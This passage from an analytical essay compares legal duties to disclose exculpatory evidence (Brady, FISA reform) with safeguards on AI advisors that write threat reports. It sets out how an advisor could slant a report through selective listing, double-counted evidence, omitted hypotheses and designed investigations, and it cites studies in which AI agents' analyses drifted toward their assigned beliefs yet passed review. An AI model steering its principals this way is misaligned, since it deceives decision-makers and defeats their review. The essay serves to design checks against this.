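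The inspector general then examined 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. The Washington Times (2020) reports an average of 20 errors per application, including claims with no supporting documents. That average covers only 25 of the applications, because the FBI could not find the supporting files for the other four.

These numbers measure record-keeping more than slant, because the auditors compared each application only with the file meant to support it. That check counts wrong dates as errors even when the application is fair, and it can miss the omission of the strongest evidence in the target's favour.

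Justice Department lawyers carried out 30 accuracy reviews and found material errors or omissions in two FISA applications from 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications*. The department concluded that there was still probable cause in both cases. It may well be right, but it was judging how much its own side's omissions mattered, much as a prosecutor does under *Brady*.

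### What Congress added in 2024

In April 2024 the U.S. Congress wrote several of these lessons into law in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). The rules have applied to new applications since August 2024, and the main ones are now in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. An application must include any "non-cumulative" information (information that doesn't just repeat other items) that is known to the applicant and "potentially exculpatory". The applicant must also certify that, to the best of their knowledge, government lawyers have received all information that might reasonably cast doubt on the application.

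This duty is broader than *Brady* because it covers items even if they would not change the result. It also covers evidence against any assessment in the application, not just against the final legal finding. In the State B case, an equivalent rule would cover the advance notice and any evidence that State B often cancels leave before exercises.

The disclosure duty is weak because it covers only "known" evidence, so an agent who never looks for contrary evidence has none to disclose. Congress partly addressed this by ordering the attorney general to issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications targeting Americans would be accurate and complete. Those reviews should catch more omissions than a check of the application alone, but Congress required them only "as appropriate" and left the details to the Justice Department.

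For applications that target Americans, the presiding judge must now also appoint one or more lawyers to look for weaknesses in the application and give the judge a written analysis. These lawyers can recommend that the government supply more information. However, the law requires them to review the application and does not mention the case file, so they may not know what to ask for. Where practicable, the judge who handled the original application now also handles any extension, and so is more likely to notice if the government's account changes.

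Officials who commit intentional misconduct before the court now face at least suspension without pay, and false declarations there can bring up to ten years in prison. These penalties deter only someone who expects an auditor to find the omission, and the Page case shows how much work finding one can take. They also do little to prevent careless omissions.

The disclosure rules described above for individual applications are in Title I of FISA and were still in force in late 2026. Title VII, however, expired on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It included Section 702, which allowed agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target, as well as matching disclosure rules for surveillance of Americans abroad.

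Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Congress had not renewed Section 702 by late November, but that existing court orders allowed collection to continue until 17 March 2027. If Congress does not act, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, so more applications will have to include exculpatory evidence. Because the applications are secret, outsiders have little chance of judging how well the new rules work.

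### Who searches, who decides and who can check

The legal systems differ mainly in how far they rely on the person who is making the case.

| | Who searches the file | Who decides what to disclose | Who else can check the file | Main consequence of an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brady* | Prosecutor | Prosecutor | Usually nobody before trial | Possible new trial |
| Texas since 2014 | Prosecutor and defence | Prosecutor, within a wider legal duty | Defence | Possible new trial |
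| Page applications | FBI agents | FBI agents | Inspector general, afterwards | Correction to the court and possible discipline |
| FISA since 2024 | FBI agents, with some case-file reviews | FBI agents and Justice Department lawyers | Case-file reviewers | At least suspension, if the misconduct was intentional |

Access to the file is probably the most important of these differences. The Page applications went through more layers of senior review than usual, but the reviewers had not received all the relevant information, and adding more reviewers of the same document would not have supplied it. A broad definition of exculpatory evidence has the same limitation, because only someone with access to the file can tell whether the applicant followed the definition.

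A second searcher also reduces bias. Agents who are convinced that a suspect is guilty tend to see contrary evidence as unimportant, and a penalty for dishonesty will not change that. Someone who has not spent months building the case has less reason to dismiss that evidence.

### How far the comparison with an AI advisor goes

A leader who reads an AI advisor's report is in much the same position as the judge in the Page case. The advisor has seen the case file and the leader has not, so the leader cannot tell whether a short list of exculpatory evidence is complete. An advisor that searches the file, decides what is relevant and writes the list has at least as much control over the disclosure as the FBI agents had.

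In some ways an AI advisor is easier to audit than an FBI agent. An agency can log every document the system retrieved, whereas investigators had to interview agents to find out what they knew. The agency can also give the same file to a second system, or to a person who had no part in the first report, and compare the lists. This would usually take much less work than the inspector general's inquiry. But the agency can learn from the log only that the advance notice reached the advisor, not how the advisor weighed it. A disclosure rule should therefore cover everything in the case file, regardless of what the advisor "knew".

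Penalties for failing to disclose evidence are hard to apply to an AI advisor, which cannot lose its pay or go to prison, so any penalty would have to fall on the developer or the agency that uses it. The agency could also withdraw the system, but a single omission would rarely be enough to distinguish a chance error from a pattern.

The foreign state also differs from a criminal suspect because it can easily add exculpatory evidence to the file. State B sent the advance notice itself, possibly to hide an attack. An exculpatory list that ignored this possibility would help State B deceive its neighbour. The advisor should still list the notice, with State B as the source, and explain how much the judgment depends on believing it.

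Finally, the legal remedies work slowly. A court can order a new trial years later, and a judge can refuse to renew a surveillance order after 90 days. A leader may have to decide on a military alert within hours and cannot undo State B's response to it. Someone other than the advisor would therefore have to check the file behind a threat report before the leader acts.

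## How a completed form can leave the conclusion tilted

Each of the three forms leaves decisions to whoever fills it in. For an exculpatory list, the writer picks the items. For a matrix, the writer chooses the columns, divides the evidence into rows and rates each cell. For a key assumptions check, the writer decides which premises to write down. An AI advisor could make all of these choices in ways a reviewer would accept and still produce a report that favours an attack.

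### Weak items on an exculpatory list

Suppose a rule requires at least one exculpatory item in every threat report. The advisor has reported only the armour and the cancelled leave. It now adds that State B's government denies planning an attack. The denial is real, but almost any government would issue one, so let its likelihood be 0.95 if State B is preparing an attack or an exercise, and 0.9 if it is making a show of force. The last figure is lower because a state that wants to frighten its neighbour has some reason not to rule out an attack.

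The list is no longer empty, but adding the denial barely changes the probability of attack, which is 12.3% with it, 12.2% without it, and 1.2% on the full file. With only the denial listed, the leader should still order an alert. The public denials in the first Carter Page application were weak for the same reason.

A reviewer can catch the denial by asking for its probability if an attack is coming and its probability if not. It is very slightly more likely before an attack, so it isn't exculpatory. An advisor could still pass that test with an item that is only just exculpatory, so the reviewer should also calculate the probability of an attack with and without the whole list. If the list barely changes the result, either the file contains no stronger exculpatory evidence or the advisor left it out, and the reviewer has to read the file to find out which.

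### One event in several rows

The leave order might reach the case file by three routes: an intercepted message, an officer's complaint to a relative, and a run of cancelled hotel bookings. If the advisor enters these as three independent reports, the order counts three times, which raises its likelihood ratio for attack against exercise from 2 to 8 and the probability of attack to 32.5%.

The matrix is even easier to tilt. The table below shows four versions of the State B case, scored by the same rule as before.

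| Version | Probability of attack | Attack score | Exercise score | Show of force score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four facts | 1.2% | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Denial replaces the hospitals and the notice | 12.3% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The same, with the leave order in three rows | 32.5% | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| All four facts, with the leave order in three rows and the hospitals and notice in one | 4.4% | −2 | −3 | −1 |

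The attack hypothesis ranks last on the full file. It ties for first, and the exercise hypothesis ranks last, when the matrix uses the denial and counts the leave order three times. An advisor might rate the denial as mildly inconsistent with an attack, and most reviewers would accept that rating. The attack would then score −1, still well ahead of the exercise at −3.

The version in the bottom row of the table includes every fact in the file, but it spreads the evidence for an attack over more rows of the matrix and the evidence against it over fewer. Merging the hospitals and the notice favors the attack hypothesis because no cell can go below −2, however unlikely the combination. The probability of an attack stays below the leader's 10% threshold, so someone who did the full calculation would not be misled into an alert, but someone who read only the scores would think an attack more likely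 than an exercise.

A reviewer can expose this by requiring each row to name the event behind it and allowing only one row per event. For any further report of the same event, the reviewer asks how much more likely that report is before an attack than in an exercise, given that State B has already cancelled leave. The hotel bookings are about equally likely in both cases, so they add nothing. Even if the first source was doubtful, all the reports together can never be stronger evidence of an attack than the cancellation order itself.

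A reviewer can also check the forms against each other. The denial is rated +2 in every column, so Heuer's fourth step would remove it from the matrix because it has no diagnostic value. The reviewer should question an item that fills the exculpatory list but drops out of the matrix.

### Which explanations get a column

Leaving out an explanation raises the probability of all the others. If the missing explanation should have a probability of q, each remaining probability is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − q). In the State B case, the exercise should have a probability of 84%, and omitting its column raises the probability of an attack from 1.2% to 7.8%, even with all four facts in the report. Omitting an explanation that should have only 10% would raise the others by a ninth, so a missing column matters mainly when its explanation is probable.

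The inconsistency scores give no warning, because deleting the exercise leaves the other two exactly as they were.

Splitting an explanation into parts also changes judgments, for psychological reasons. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Tversky and Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

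s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

People usually give more total support to the parts of an event than to the event described as a whole, because naming the parts brings possibilities to mind. This is called the unpacking effect. Suppose a leader gives "attack" a support of 8 and "no attack" a support of 92, so the judged probability of attack is 8%. The advisor then replaces "attack" with a raid, the seizure of a border town and a full invasion, and the leader gives these 5, 4 and 3. The judged probability of attack rises to 12 ÷ (12 + 92), or 11.5%. The leader now has reason to order an alert, even though the facts have not changed.

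Splitting hypotheses can also lower the judged probability of attack. If the advisor keeps "attack" as one hypothesis and splits "no attack" into an exercise, a show of force and a response to unrest, with support of 70, 30 and 20, that probability falls to 6.3%. An advisor could do this to play down a real threat.

The effect is common but not universal. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the parts sometimes received more probability than the theory predicts and sometimes less, so a reviewer can't assume that a split raised the estimate. But the 50 UK analysts in the tribes experiment did behave as the theory predicts, giving four probabilities that totalled well over 100%.

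Software that starts every column with the same prior can produce a similar error without any psychological bias. With three columns, equal priors gave the attack hypothesis a probability of 11.8%. If the advisor splits that hypothesis into three columns that fit the evidence equally well, their combined probability rises to 28.7%, only because attack now has three of the five columns.

AI models may also give inconsistent answers about wholes and parts. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tested models that choose between options after looking at an image. Ordinary training on correct answers made one model 5.8 percentage points more accurate, but the model still gave a merged option 12.3 points less, on average, than its parts. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven leading language models obey the law of total probability, under which the probability of an event must equal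 the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance. The models' performance differed about 4.5-fold, and persistent violations were a sign that the answer was wrong.

A reviewer can ask the advisor for the probability of an attack as a whole, ask separately for the probability of each kind of attack, and check whether the separate estimates add up to the overall one. A mismatch shows that the estimate depends on how the question is worded, though it does not prove that the advisor is steering the conclusion.

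Missing columns are harder to detect. Heuer's book describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed three of the main branches, the mechanics mostly failed to count the missing cases under "all other problems". Reviewers who check a finished matrix for gaps will probably do badly too. They should write down their own explanations from the original question before opening the advisor's matrix.

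### Ratings that lean the same way

The advisor still rates the cells when the rows and columns are fixed. Suppose it moves each of the 12 likelihoods in the State B case by 0.1 in whichever direction favours an attack. A reviewer would have little reason to object to a likelihood of 0.3 instead of 0.2 for seeing hospitals without blood before an attack. Together, the 12 changes raise the probability of attack from 1.2% to 6.1%. If the advisor also raises the prior for an attack from 5% to 10%, and lowers the prior for an exercise by the same five points, the probability of attack rises to 12.0%.

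Moving each cell in the matrix by at most one point gives the attack a score of −1 and the other two explanations −3 each. Participants in the USS Iowa experiment showed the same kind of bias.

A recent study of AI data analysis shows how well a set of choices that favours one conclusion can hold up under review. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. In the instructions, they described some agents as believing one answer and others as believing the opposite. They instructed all the agents to analyse the data rigorously, and did not instruct any to reach a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and reported one.

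The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions tested, even on a version of the immigration data in which the researchers had randomly broken any link between immigration and welfare attitudes. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. Panels of human reviewers checked a sample of 40 and passed 31 by majority, although the reviewers agreed with one another only weakly.

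The researchers had logged every step, so they could see where the slant arose. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round of modelling, but their results diverged as they decided what to try next. They then tended to report a model that suited their belief. A reviewer who sees only the final report can't see how the agents chose which models to try or which one to report.

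Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave their AI auditor the full transcript of each analysis, including the code. This helped, and the auditor rejected 57% of analyses by agents strongly encouraged to find support, compared with 23% by agents given neutral instructions. But the analyses it approved still leaned in the direction of the instructions. Depending on the dataset, agents strongly encouraged to find support were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to call the hypothesis supported than agents told it was implausible.

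The two experiments had different results on how much an agent's belief alone matters. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect compared with telling it to look for support. The difference may arise because Miao and colleagues' agents had more rounds in which to drift. An advisor that drafts one matrix and submits it may therefore be less of a problem than one that drafts dozens and keeps the most alarming one.

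Miao and colleagues propose comparing a conclusion with the alternatives using an m-value, the probability that an acceptable analysis, drawn from all those an analyst might have chosen, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they run many AI agents with varied beliefs, keep every analysis that passes review, and see where the reported result falls among them. A reference set for the immigration question cost about $100. When they compared human research teams' results with this set, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%.

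Applying the same idea to a threat report would mean having many runs complete the matrix from the same case file. If nearly all of them put the probability of attack between 0.5% and 5%, a report of 12% needs explaining even if each of its ratings is defensible. The reviewer could also compare individual cells with the typical rating. If honest errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all 12 errors would lean towards attack only once in 4,096 cases. But they aren't fully independent, because a sincere belief that State B is aggressive would tilt every cell. The m-value also depends on which agents supply the comparison. If they all share the advisor's slant, the slanted report will look typical.

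### When silence reveals what the advisor left out

Economists have studied a more optimistic possibility, that a reader can defeat selective reporting just by being suspicious. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is bad. Concealing a fact would therefore make the buyer think worse of the product than the truth would, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision. Milgrom proved that this happens in every equilibrium of his model, that is, whenever neither side could do better by changing its behaviour and the buyer's beliefs fit the salesman's strategy.

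In the case of State B, the leader would have to know that the advisor prefers to raise the alarm, and that the file contains a report on the hospitals' blood stocks and a record of whether State B gave notice of an exercise. If the advisor mentions neither item, the leader assumes that the stocks are missing and that State B gave notice. The leader then arrives at 1.2%, so the advisor gains nothing by leaving the two items out.

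The argument requires that the advisor cannot lie, that communication costs nothing, and that the leader knows which conclusion the advisor favors. Above all, the leader must be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", an assumption Milgrom himself called extreme.

He also examined the case where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest of these. Threat reports are also short, and one might include only the armour and the cancelled leave, the two facts in State B's file that are the strongest evidence of an attack. A leader who understood this selection would not be fooled on average, but would still lose the information in the other two facts.

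Full disclosure also breaks down if the reader doesn't know whether the evidence exists. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives this as one explanation for why company managers withhold forecasts that would interest their shareholders. Shareholders can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) developed the argument and found that managers disclose only part of what they know.

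Suppose the leader has read about the armour and the leave but does not know whether anyone has reported on the blood stocks. The advisor would mention a report of full stocks, which is alarming, and hide a report of missing ones. If it says nothing about the stocks, they may be missing, or nobody may have looked. The table assumes that a report is equally likely whatever State B intends, and that the advisor cannot prove it has no report.

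| Leader's estimate that the file contains a report on blood stocks | Probability of attack after the advisor's silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 11.4% |

In the top row, the leader can learn as much from the advisor's silence as from disclosure. As the leader becomes less sure that a report exists, they can infer less from silence. If they think the chance that one exists is below about 28%, a rational leader who fully understands the advisor's motives should still order an alert.

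The matching check is an index of the case file, produced by the system that stores the documents rather than by the advisor. The index doesn't need to contain the reports themselves. If the leader's staff can see that the file has an entry on medical supplies but the threat report doesn't mention any, they are close to the top row of the table. With an exculpatory list that the advisor compiled alone, they are further down.

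### Choosing what to look for

Someone who discloses all their evidence can still choose what evidence to collect. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who must report the full result of his investigation but can choose how to design it, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The design that wins the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

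The same arithmetic applies to State B's neighbour, with a 5% prior and a 10% threshold. Of 100 such cases, five are real attacks. An advisor that wants alerts could design an investigation that raises the alarm in all five and in 45 of the other 95. The leader sees 50 alarms, of which five are real, so each alarm means a 10% chance of attack. At exactly 10% the leader is indifferent, and under the model's assumptions an indifferent reader does what the sender wants. With slightly fewer false alarms, the leader would prefer to order the alert. The advisor can therefore trigger alerts in up to half of all cases without lying or omitting anything. In general, the maximum share is the prior divided by the threshold.

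The leader is no worse off than with no advisor. Never ordering an alert would mean five missed attacks, each nine times as harmful as a needless alert, for a total harm of 45. Following the advisor means 45 needless alerts, which also add up to a harm of 45. An investigation designed to find the truth would have reduced the harm to nearly zero, so the advisor has used all the value of the information for its own purpose.

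Such a design might mean requesting satellite passes over tank parks, which fill up before attacks and many exercises, and never asking about blood supplies. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland* as a reason their prosecutor cannot hide results, so their model already includes the duty to disclose exculpatory evidence, and the prosecutor still doubles the conviction rate. An exculpatory list drawn honestly from the whole case file would have the same weakness if the advisor had shaped the file.

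The result depends on strong assumptions. The advisor and the leader must share the same prior, and the leader must know how the investigation works and update beliefs correctly. The advisor must commit to a design before learning the answer and must control all the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the prosecutor's plan could fail if an unexpected witness appeared, because the prosecutor would have to report the witness. An advisor that reads files compiled by other people has much less control over the evidence than one that also writes the requests for new intelligence.

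*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the commitment assumption does not fit language models, because a language model writes its advice after seeing the information and cannot bind itself to a verifiable policy. This is a fair criticism of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model as a description, though a system that handles thousands of cases in the same way comes closer to a fixed policy than a human adviser does. The ceiling of half of all cases still holds for a rational leader who understands the setup, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can. It does not protect a leader who takes reports at face value.

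Whether models would exploit these opportunities is a separate question. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the persuasion framework to measure how much a model can gain from choosing what to reveal. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in a simpler game in which the model is given a number, has an incentive to make the reader guess too high, and sends one message. Even when told to maximise their own payoff, the models mostly announced the true number plus a constant equal to their own bias, which a reader who knew the bias could subtract. But when the researchers told the reasoning models how many intervals the theoretical optimum had, they named the correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model. The reasoning models could therefore be strategically vague, but weren't without prompting. The game had only one fact, so it did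 not test how models select facts from a case file.

### Whether each added requirement narrows the room for steering

A defender of the forms could accept all of this and still argue that each requirement removes at least some misleading reports. An advisor who must complete three forms has more checks to pass than one who completes none, and a reviewer has more to question.

Some requirements only remove options. A rule against false statements, for example, removes every report that contains one. But a rule that requires an additional section also lets the advisor choose what goes into it. The denial met the requirement for exculpatory evidence without changing the probability of attack. Similarly, a rule that every matrix must contain at least five hypotheses would encourage the advisor to split the attack hypothesis into three.

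A requirement can also make a report more misleading by changing what readers infer from omissions. A reader who infers nothing from what the two-fact report omits puts the probability of attack at 12.2%. If the report has a list headed "evidence against hostile intent" with the denial as its only entry, the reader may reasonably conclude that State B gave no notice and raise that estimate to 28.4%. The requirement has then more than doubled the reader's error, because the reader trusted the list to be complete.

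The requirements that reliably help are specific. If the form requires only contrary evidence, the advisor can omit State B's advance notice of an exercise and still comply. If it includes the question of whether State B gave notice, the advisor must either report the notice or write something false, which an ordinary fact-check can catch. The key assumptions check would improve in the same way if the reviewer wrote three premises in advance: that each row describes a separate event, that the columns include every plausible explanation, and that the chosen facts fairly represent the file. The advisor would have to say whether each premise holds, and a reviewer with the file could test the answers.

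Someone has to think of specific questions beforehand, and a fixed list goes out of date. State B might also learn which questions its neighbour always asks and arrange reassuring answers. Still, in this case, asking about the notice would have brought the estimate down to 5.3% and prevented the alert.

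## How readers respond when a report includes contrary evidence

Even if an audit gets State B's advance notice into the threat report, the leader still has to give it the right weight. The calculations so far have assumed a reader who updates by Bayes' rule, but real readers argue with what they read. Psychologists have studied how people respond to contrary evidence for decades. Some of their results support including an exculpatory list, while others suggest that a list can make readers more confident in the conclusion it should temper.

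### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that many biased judgments arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one on each side. People in this situation usually find fault with the study they dislike and become more extreme. Telling participants to be as fair as possible did little to prevent this, but it worked to have them ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

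In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had found something similar with general-knowledge questions. Participants chose one of two answers and stated how confident they were. Those who first wrote down a reason against their choice were less overconfident, but writing a reason for it made no difference, perhaps because they had already thought of some.

Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggest that the technique works partly by making people less certain. In an experiment on choosing suppliers, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, it reduced the influence of a high past score by about 0.3 standard deviations on some ratings but not on others. It can also backfire. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways an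 event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable, apparently because they took the difficulty of thinking of ten as a sign that few alternatives existed.

In these studies, people mostly did the thinking themselves, whereas the reader of an exculpatory list receives arguments that someone else has written, which may work differently. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave 251 people false information, retracted it, and tried to undo its lingering influence. Counter-arguments supplied by the researchers had a very large effect, while asking people to write their own had a medium one. But these participants already knew that the original information was false, whereas a leader who reads about State B's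 armour gets no retraction, because the report is true.

A leader who already expects an attack may also read the list more critically than the warning. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in two experiments that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and then judge them to be weaker.

### Contrary evidence that comes with a rebuttal

Persuasion researchers have long compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which mention opposing arguments. In a 1991 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments), Mike Allen found that two-sided messages persuade more than one-sided ones if they refute the opposing arguments, and less if they don't. Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 review found the same pattern overall, although unanswered opposing arguments did no harm in advertising. The average effects were small, with correlations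 of about 0.08 for messages with a refutation and −0.05 for those without.

An advisor could easily write its exculpatory list in the more persuasive form, for example, "State B gave advance notice of an exercise, but states have used exercises as cover for attacks before." The rebuttal is true, and an auditor would find the notice on the list. But the likelihoods in the State B case already allow for deception, since they give an attacking state a 30% chance of announcing an exercise. A reader who dismisses the notice because of the rebuttal counts deception twice. If the advisor adds that an army can fly in blood within hours, and the reader dismisses the hospital evidence too, the probability of attack returns to 12.2%, as if the list were empty.

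Rebuttals can also make readers more resistant to contrary evidence that arrives later. In the early 1960s William McGuire compared this effect to vaccination. He and his colleagues showed people weak attacks on beliefs that nobody around them questioned, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, and refuted each attack. These people later withstood a stronger attack better than people who had read only arguments in favour of the belief. A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains put the average protection at 0.43 standard deviations compared with no preparation. A leader who reads a rebuttal of the exercise explanation in Monday's report may therefore be harder to convince when an ambassador brings better evidence for it on Thursday.

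A list of contrary evidence can backfire even without rebuttals if its items are weak. In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people to predict the outcomes of public policies. Those who saw one weak piece of favourable evidence thought success less likely than those who saw none, even though other participants had rated the same evidence as favourable. The researchers attribute this to people focusing on the weak cause they are given and forgetting the other ways the outcome could come about. A leader who reads only that State B denies planning an attack might likewise stop considering exercises as an explanation.

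Samuel Barnett, Thomas Griffiths and Robert Hawkins offered a different explanation in 2022. In their experiment, weak evidence backfired when people expected the speaker to make the best case available, because a weak best case implies that nothing stronger exists. Fernbach's team had already run an experiment to rule this out, so the cause is still in dispute. The two accounts call for different remedies. If Barnett's team is right, readers who know that the advisor has no interest in making the best case for peace should not take a weak list to mean that nothing stronger exists. That knowledge won't help if Fernbach's team is right, and readers will need a reminder of the other explanations.

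### Warning the reader about the advisor

An agency might instead disclose that the adviser could be slanted and rely on the leader to allow for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure with human advisers in 2005. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar they had seen only briefly, with help from advisers who had studied it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. Those advisers suggested about $20 on average when the estimator did not know about this incentive, and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, and their average estimate rose from about $17 to $18.

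Later experiments found less harm from disclosure. Using a different advice game, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that disclosing an adviser's incentive neither helped nor hurt. The harm in the original experiment also came largely from advisers who exaggerated more once the estimator knew about their incentive. An AI adviser could not exaggerate in response to a warning added after its report was finished.

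Tests of warnings about AI have also had conflicting results. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that such models can present information selectively. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that movement by 48%. Also telling people which side the model would take had no detectable additional effect.

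A study in *Science Advances* found the opposite, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. About 2,500 people consulted an AI tool while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the tool's position, and warnings before or after the task made no difference. Warnings may be less useful to people who have put the argument into their own words. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect either. But that AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so readers had less reason to resist.

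Even an effective warning does not help a reader tell a slanted report from a fair one. Suppose the warning halves how far any report moves the leader's estimate from its initial 5%. The two-fact report on State B then raises the estimate to 8.6% instead of 12.2%, which prevents the needless alert. But a fair report that should raise it to 14% would raise it only to 9.5%, and the leader would ignore a threat that justified an alert.

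### Reading a model's case for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something close to an exculpatory list written by an AI system. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. Its initial answer was correct on three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers.

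| | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Participants who read both arguments | 0.73 |
| Participants who did not | 0.69 |
| The model alone | 0.75 |

The difference between the two groups of participants could easily be due to chance, and neither group beat the model. But reading both arguments did make people move less toward the model's answer. Participants who read them typically multiplied the odds they gave that answer by about three during the conversation, compared with about five for those who had not. Those who read the arguments also did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

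This result is more encouraging for an auditor than the overall accuracy suggests, because an exculpatory list needs to help when the advisor is wrong, and an average over mostly correct answers can hide that benefit. However, readers of both arguments were worse calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched the truth less well. Their Brier score was 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The researchers point out that deferring to a model that is right three times out of four is a fairly good policy, and the arguments made people defer less.

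Participants who caught the model's errors often did so because the model contradicted itself. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer after the model first gave a wrong one. In 40 of these, the participant drew out contradictory information, combined several of the model's replies to work out the answer, or both. In another 20, the model switched to the correct answer and argued for it. A consistent advisor would give a leader fewer such clues. The researchers also instructed the model to argue for both answers, whereas a slanted advisor might argue the other side badly.

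Their second experiment resembles a key assumptions check in which the advisor lists the points to verify. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, reading a model's answer to each question and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's own list of questions to investigate. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 0.73 with it and 0.74 without it. Experts had judged that whenever the model was wrong, at least one question on its list would probably point a non-expert in the right direction, though often fewer than half the questions would. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

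### Evidence without a recommendation

These participants all knew which answer the model preferred. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes removing the recommendation, a design he calls "evaluative AI". He compares most decision-support software to a friend who helps with a hard decision by announcing the right choice and defending it, and argues that people respond by following its advice blindly or ignoring it. Evaluative AI would be more like a friend who asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. This would leave the person in control of which hypotheses to explore.

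He also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that bears on how a leader should use such a tool. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software's display was based on the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a hypothesis and all its rivals taken together. Positive values support the hypothesis and negative values count against it. For the hypothesis that State B is preparing an attack, the four facts would have these weights:

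| | Weight of evidence for an attack |
|---|---|
| Armour near the border | +0.34 |
| Officers' leave cancelled | +0.64 |
| Field hospitals without blood stocks | −1.48 |
| Exercise notified in advance | −0.97 |

In the experiment, one group saw the software's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. A third saw the evidence on all three prices and no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the software's prediction was wrong for half of them.

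| | Prediction with its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on every price, no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Showing the evidence on every price greatly reduced over-reliance on the software, made people's probabilities more accurate, and took no more time. It also made people somewhat more likely to depart from a correct prediction. If both effects stayed the same size, this format would reduce the total number of times people wrongly agreed or disagreed with the software only if the software was wrong more than about 24% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong on half the houses, which favoured the format. For reliable software, the format is justified only if wrongly agreeing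 does more harm than wrongly disagreeing.

The format also fails if the evidence is misleading. In a follow-up in which participants explained their choices, the display for one house pointed strongly to a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium. The correct answer was high. The researchers call this "deceptive evidence", although nobody had made it misleading on purpose. If an advisor put only the armour and the cancelled leave into the State B display, both weights would be positive and the leader would see no sign of a problem.

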